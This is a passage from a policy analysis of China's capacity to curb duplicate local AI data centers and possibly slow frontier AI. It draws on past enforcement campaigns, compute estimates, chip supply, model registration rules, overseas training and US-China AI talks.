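The drive had a faster effect on polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. Its price rose from about 35 yuan per kilogram in mid-2025 to more than 50 yuan that September, largely because buyers expected Beijing to force factories to close. Producers set up a joint company in December to buy and shut down surplus capacity. But in January 2026, the market regulator warned them that fixing output or prices together would break competition law. Beijing also ended export tax rebates for solar products from April 2026, making it harder for weak companies to survive by selling abroad.

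Higher prices had given polysilicon producers some relief by early 2026, but they still had far more capacity than they could use. No central agency had told each province which factories to close, and provincial leaders had reason to wait for factories in other provinces to close first.

### When restraint worked

Five conditions seem to have helped Beijing restrain local governments. Beijing prohibited something specific, inspectors could find the sites, and few businesses qualified for an exception. Senior leaders also kept paying attention, and obeying the order did not undermine another of their goals.

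| Campaign | Clear prohibition | Visible sites | Few exceptions | Sustained attention | No rival central goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tieben, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Partly | Plant stopped, industry grew |
| Steel capacity, 2016–2017 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Capacity fell, output rose |
| Induction furnaces, 2017 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | Yes | Large sites only | Yes | It faded | Yes | Large mines closed, hidden ones returned |
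| Private tutoring, 2021 | Yes | Companies only | Partly | It faded | Mostly | Companies closed, private tutors remained |
| Electric cars and solar, 2024–2026 | No | Factories, but not costs | No | Yes | No | Some prices rose, capacity remained |

The campaign against induction furnaces is the closest parallel to slowing AI development, but it also shows that a ban alone is not enough, since Beijing had tried to eliminate the furnaces before and failed. In 2017, unlike before, officials cut off the furnaces' supply of scrap metal, and two deputy governors had just been punished for letting mills restart.

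The broader steel cuts fit this pattern less well. They reduced capacity even though Beijing also wanted to protect jobs and economic growth. Central government money for workers helped, as did rising prices, which benefited the mills that stayed open. Polysilicon also fits poorly, because prices rose before Beijing had prohibited anything. Expectations of a crackdown made buyers willing to pay more but did not lead many factories to close.

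The 2021 campaign against bitcoin mining met nearly all the conditions for success, but mining still came back. A hidden mine makes money as long as the bitcoin it produces is worth more than the electricity it uses, and local officials may see little reason to look for one that causes no trouble. To prevent mining from returning, Beijing would have had to keep watching for as long as it was profitable.

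These conditions were drawn from the same few cases, so they naturally fit most of them. No campaign has been repeated with only one condition changed, so we can't isolate the effect of each condition. The cases are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how often restraint will succeed.

### Which conditions AI data centers meet

Large AI data centers are easy to find, even in satellite images. Small server rooms are harder to notice, but counties usually want credit for their computing centers, whereas Xiao had to hide his mine.

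Senior leaders have also kept returning to the subject, though Xi's mixed messages leave local officials unsure whether he wants them to build less.

AI data centers meet the other three conditions poorly. Beijing has not published a general ban on small or duplicate centers. It has only called for "orderly" growth and issued rules that suitable projects can satisfy. The exceptions cover much of the industry, including the national hubs, the telecom companies and any region that can call itself suitable. Most importantly, central leaders want more computing power. In its 2021 rules on cryptocurrency mining, Beijing told officials to distinguish mining from big data and cloud computing so that the crackdown would not harm industries it wanted to promote.

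That distinction was fairly easy to make because bitcoin machines can do little except mine. A useless AI center, however, may contain the same chips as a busy one. An inspector would have to read customer contracts and computer logs to tell them apart, and a city could mislead the inspector by having one of its own companies sign up as a customer.

Closing existing data centers would cost local governments more than closing cryptocurrency mines did. Miners took their machines abroad, but a financing vehicle that shut its data center would still owe the bank for the chips. The steel cuts are a better precedent, since Beijing helped pay for the workers who lost their jobs. For AI, Beijing would have to decide who covers the debt, and if it paid, other cities could be encouraged to take the same risk.

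Stopping new projects is more realistic. Beijing could, for example, bar financing vehicles from buying AI chips until an unrelated customer has signed a contract and paid a deposit. Inspectors could check the contract, the payment and the date the chips arrived. Alibaba and the telecom companies would remain free to build. The order against foreign chips in state-funded centers was similarly specific, and it reportedly stopped some projects within weeks.

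## Whether Beijing could slow AI development

To slow AI development, Beijing would have to restrain the companies that train China's most capable models, and few of them depend on a county's data center. Beijing's trouble with duplicate projects is therefore limited evidence that it couldn't slow AI. It is partly true that local officials earn promotion by expanding AI, control the projects, and evade orders they dislike, but these claims describe county data centers much better than frontier models.

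### Whether local officials could prevent a slowdown

Local officials gain from AI projects, particularly in counties, where economic results seem to matter most for promotion. But they gain from things they can report, such as investment and computing capacity, so a mayor gets little extra credit when a local company's next model reasons better than its last one. Higher Party committees can also change what they reward. In 2016, provincial leaders raised their own targets for closing steel mills once they saw how much Beijing cared. The promotion system explains why officials won't slow AI on their own, but it gives them little reason to defy a clear order from the people who promote them.

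Local governments have less control over AI projects than they appear to. A city supplies land and permits, but it doesn't employ the researchers or own most of the chips. If Beijing told ByteDance to stop training a model in Ulanqab, the city could not continue the training without the company. Local governments have some influence over startups in which they hold shares, though these stakes can be small and indirect. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 18 government bodies together held 18.1 percent of the Beijing company behind Moonshot, all through funds or partnerships. The national pension fund held 7.4 percent, and one district's asset office held 0.1 percent.

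The evidence for evasion is better, since some cryptocurrency miners went underground after the 2021 ban. But training a frontier model would be harder to hide. A bitcoin machine can earn money on its own in a shed, while frontier training takes thousands of chips constantly exchanging data and a team of engineers who know what they are working on. The company would have to trust every one of them to keep quiet, and it could hardly release the model without revealing that it had broken the rules.

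Divisions within Beijing may be a bigger obstacle than local officials. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy policy, including the Three Gorges Dam, for *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that authority below the top leaders was so divided among ministries and provinces that large projects advanced only through long bargaining. Scholars now call this "fragmented authoritarianism." An AI slowdown could involve the Cyberspace Administration for models, the NDRC for computing power and MIIT for industry, and each would have its own interests. Ministries have less room to bargain, however, when the top leaders agree on a policy and keep paying attention to it.

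### Who trains the leading models, and where

An order to slow frontier training would go to perhaps a dozen companies. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), ByteDance and Alibaba. The rest would be Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and a few others.

These companies have a fairly small share of the world's computing power. About 10 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for chips that Chinese companies own, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

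Epoch AI has also estimated the capacity of individual sites from satellite images and other evidence. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and on its page about VNET's campus.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Chips |
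|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 |

Together the three sites have about 236,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate of 2.7 million for all the compute Chinese users can access, including foreign cloud services. The newsletter's Aqib Zakaria made that estimate by counting chips, and a colleague who estimated workloads instead got 2.8 million. If the total is about right, the three sites hold almost 9 percent of it.

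It is harder to measure how concentrated computing power is among companies. Epoch AI's ownership data group all Chinese buyers together, so they don't show how much computing power DeepSeek or ByteDance has. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that Epoch's figures for Chinese systems are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Some large sites are probably missing from the data.

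Even so, these campuses are far larger than a county computing center. An H100 peaks at about 1 P with 16-bit numbers, so a 100 P center is equivalent to about 100 of them. VNET's campus alone equals more than 1,200 such centers.

American developers work on an even larger scale. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about seven times the capacity of the three Chinese campuses.

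### Why closing idle centers could speed up frontier AI

If Beijing closed 100 idle county centers of 100 P each, China would lose about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the computing capacity of one campus in Ulanqab. The leading developers would hardly be affected, because they weren't using those chips. They might benefit if the closures left more chips for them to buy.

China's chip shortage makes this plausible. Saige Dadao estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced production lines, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Huawei gets about 43 percent of that capacity, the chip designer Cambricon gets about 11 percent, and more than ten other companies share the rest. If local governments stopped buying chips from lesser-known brands, some of those companies might need less of SMIC's capacity, and Huawei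 could take it over. Shifting a tenth of SMIC's output would provide about 260,000 chips.

However, advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that a shortage of this memory limits China's 2026 output to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips in the class of Huawei's 910C. SMIC's figure covers many kinds of chip, so the two estimates don't directly conflict. But if memory is the bottleneck, giving Huawei more of SMIC's capacity won't help much until memory makers produce more.

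Closing idle centers would free less electricity than closing busy ones, because idle chips use much less power. It could also free grid connections, but only for developers that want to build in the same area.

Some local projects are large enough that stopping them could slow AI development. In July 2026, work began on a 5.1 billion yuan center in Qingyang, Gansu, with 8,860 racks in its first phase and a design meant for 100,000 chips, according to Saige Dadao. At the cost per chip of VNET's campus, the budget would buy and house only about 11,000 H100-equivalents, so a tenant would probably have to bring its own chips. If that tenant were DeepSeek, Beijing would slow a frontier developer by stopping the project as a duplicate, at least until DeepSeek found another site.

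### The case that Beijing could slow AI

Beijing has a lot of power over the economy. It appoints provincial leaders, owns the largest banks and telecom companies, and issues licenses that developers need. Some of these powers could affect a private AI company more than others.

The Party's appointment lists cover governors and the heads of major state companies, but not the founders of DeepSeek or ByteDance. Beijing can still punish private companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's public share offering, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. Founders who remember this would take requests from Beijing very seriously.

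State banks would have less influence. They could refuse to lend to companies that build data centers for rent, but ByteDance and Tencent can buy chips with their own profits. The telecom companies could disconnect a data center from the internet, and under the draft plan for a national network, they would operate most of the network's computing sites. But a developer with its own chips could continue a training run already under way, since most of the data travels inside the building.

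Control over the chip supply is probably Beijing's best tool. A developer can't make up for a lack of chips with loans or local government support, and most new domestic chips come from a handful of factories. Beijing could tell SMIC and Huawei which customers to supply. It can also stop foreign chips at the border. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials initially blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, according to reports cited by TIME, though the article also quotes a warning that China has an incentive to appear to be blocking chips.

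US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. If Beijing did discourage the purchases, it accepted slower progress for its own developers in order to become more self-reliant.

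Rationing would be easier because chips are already scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Developers can't easily turn to another domestic supplier if Huawei refuses them.

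This kind of control could extend to many smuggled chips, because Chinese officials may know about them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China in breach of American export rules by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Importing these chips does not necessarily break Chinese law. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese customs records may therefore cover many of the chips that Washington has trouble tracing.

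### Model registration as an existing brake

China already has one procedure that can delay an AI product. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a developer must complete a safety assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the requirement covers nearly every general chatbot. The developer tests its model and applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which runs its own checks and passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing.

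A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the reviewers look for. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The developer has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer.

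None of this measures how much computing power the developer used or how capable the model is. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company or research institute uses internally, and services that it doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore finish training a model before applying, and use that model to help build the next one while waiting.

Baidu's experience shows how this can slow a product without slowing research. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. In June, while it waited, the company announced an improved version of the underlying model.

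The government could use registration to slow AI releases further by testing models for dangerous capabilities or temporarily refusing new applications. Officials already have the staff, forms and contacts at each company. To slow research as well, they would need to intervene before training starts.

### Three possible orders

How well Beijing could slow AI depends on what it orders. The table compares an order against duplicate data centers with two orders that would affect AI more directly.

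| Order | Who must obey | Main tools | Likely evasion | How violations would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop duplicate local centers | Thousands of local governments and their companies | Project approval, bank credit, grid connections | Splitting or relabeling projects | Tenders, chip deliveries, site inspections |
| Pause training above a compute threshold | About a dozen developers and their computing suppliers | Direct orders, computer logs, chip rationing | Splitting runs, renting abroad | Logs, employees, surprisingly capable new models |
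| Slow deployment across the economy | Ministries, local governments and a vast number of companies | Registration, app stores, an end to subsidies and targets | Running downloaded models privately | Easily for public apps, rarely for internal use |

### Stopping duplicate local centers

Saige Dadao, citing the National Data Administration, reports that China had more than 500 intelligent computing centers in operation by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. Inspectors could easily find most of these centers. Local governments held 458 tenders related to such centers in 2024, and the buyer of the equipment is public information in a tender.

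Deciding which projects count as duplicates would be much harder, especially if officials relabeled a center as something like a hospital computing platform. A strict order would probably still prevent a lot of waste, because banks could refuse to finance any project without an outside customer. But it would do little to slow frontier AI, since ByteDance and Alibaba have real uses for their chips.

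### Pausing large training runs

A compute threshold limits the total number of calculations that go into a model. For many language models, the number is roughly:

C = 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about 30 times as many as V3 used. A Chinese threshold at that level would not have covered V3, which was one of the country's best models at the time.

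The next table shows how long different sites would need to reach two possible thresholds, assuming their chips run at 35 percent of peak 16-bit speed throughout.

| Site | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 100 P county center | 9 years | 91 years |
| 1,000 P city center | 11 months | 9 years |
| VNET's campus in Ulanqab | 3 days | 27 days |

Even with the lower threshold, regulators could ignore almost every county center and focus on a few large campuses. Beijing could summon the dozen or so leading developers to a meeting and have most of them stop within days.

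Checking that they had stopped would take more work. Satellite images can show whether a site is running. Epoch AI concluded that buildings in Horinger were operating, based partly on colored traces that moving cooling fans left in the images. At Zhangbei, it inferred from snow in some fan openings that those chillers were off. But a campus training a model looks much the same from above as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would need computer logs to tell the difference, and the national computing platform might help them decide where to look.

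Developers could also try to stay under the threshold on paper. A company might split a long training run in two and describe the second as an update to an existing model. It could also use distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers and so needs less training of its own. The White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's models. Regulators could deal with split runs by counting all the computing that went into a model and its earlier versions, but distillation would be hard to count.

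Research would continue during the pause. Epoch AI analyzed three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final training run accounted for a minority of spending on research computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which are often small enough to fall below any reasonable threshold. Chinese developers are also used to having less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and companies with so little computing power try to compete by using it more efficiently. If they found better methods during a pause, they could make up much of the lost time afterward.

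Beijing's enforcement campaigns may also be too short-lived to sustain a permanent limit on AI development. Nicole Ning Liu, Carlos Wing-Hung Lo, Xueyong Zhan and Wei Wang (2015) define campaign-style enforcement as an extraordinary mobilization of officials to achieve a specific goal within a set time. They found that clear goals and strong political backing improved compliance during China's energy-saving campaign of 2006 to 2010. This approach suits a six-month pause. But the longer competitors obey a pause, the more a company gains by breaking it, so a permanent limit would need regular inspections that continue after leaders have moved on to other priorities.

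### Computing power outside China

A developer could also obey the pause at home and train its model abroad. According to a Financial Times report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their Qwen and Doubao models. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

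Beijing can tell Alibaba to stop training a model in Malaysia just as it can in Hebei, because the company's headquarters and senior managers are in China. Enforcing the order in Malaysia would be harder, because Chinese inspectors can't enter a data center there without permission, and the owner might refuse to hand over its logs. A company could also rent computing power through an intermediary or move a research team to Singapore.

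Washington is now trying to close this route for its own reasons. A rule the US Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026, requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center they know will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." This metric combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. By Nvidia's specifications, the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of VNET's campus.

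The rule covers linked data centers and indirect access through intermediaries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also apply to chips already installed in foreign data centers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition period, so it is too early to know how much Chinese training the rule will stop.

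If it works, the rule could slow Chinese frontier AI more than anything Beijing has done so far. It could also make a later Chinese pause easier to enforce, since developers would have to do more of their training in China.

### Slowing deployment

Beijing could quickly slow the spread of public AI services. The Cyberspace Administration could stop registering models and tell app stores to remove existing AI apps. Companies can switch off parts of a service at short notice. During the national college entrance exam in June 2025, several developers disabled photo recognition in their chatbots so that students couldn't use it to cheat.

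Most economic use of AI happens out of public view, inside offices, factories and other companies' software. To slow it, the State Council would have to reverse its AI Plus plan, and cities would have to end vouchers and drop targets they had only just adopted. Each ministry would probably ask to exempt its own sector, so Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account of bargaining fits this order best.

Open-weight models would make enforcement even harder. Their developers publish the numbers that the models learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. A factory could keep using a DeepSeek model on its own servers after Beijing had closed DeepSeek's app. The authorities could forbid new releases and remove copies from Chinese websites, but they couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. The authorities would probably learn about private use only from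 employees, software suppliers or a routine inspection.

Slower deployment could even help developers train better models. Much of their computing power goes to answering users, and if people used AI less, developers could use some of that power for training. The benefit would be limited because Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Developers would also lose revenue, which is already low. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

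### Whether Beijing wants to slow AI

A pause on large training runs looks feasible for a limited time, but Beijing has given no public sign of wanting one. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks by 2030. At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Xi asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, according to Xinhua, but he presented this as a goal alongside faster progress.

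Rivalry with the United States makes restraint less attractive to Beijing. Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. This gives Chinese leaders reason to think the United States would use a Chinese pause to get further ahead. A joint pause might suit Beijing better, because Chinese developers would not fall further behind, but American leaders could object that it would give China time to catch up. Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped.

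China and the United States have started to talk about AI risks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold regular dialogues, with the next in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

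A US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the governments still had to settle what counts as an incident and who would answer. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

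Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Before the summit, he had expected the countries to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

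None of the announced commitments limits how companies train models. Both governments can keep humans in charge of weapons and still build more capable AI as fast as possible. Testing could eventually lead to limits if both governments found the same dangerous capability and agreed not to release models that had it.

Beijing's attitude could also change abruptly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, argues that China has regulated AI leniently because its leaders want the industry to grow. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes a cycle in which Chinese agencies hold back from regulating technology companies for years, then crack down together once the top leaders signal concern. She worries that lenient AI rules could let risks build up until a crisis triggers a similar crackdown.

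A serious accident involving a Chinese model might therefore do more to change Beijing's policy than years of dialogue. In 2020 and 2021, the leadership accepted large losses at China's most successful technology companies when it thought the companies threatened financial stability or its own control. If it came to see frontier AI as a similar threat, it could order a pause within days. But officials would then have to choose a threshold, find the overseas training runs and write the exceptions during the crisis, which would give companies many chances to keep working.
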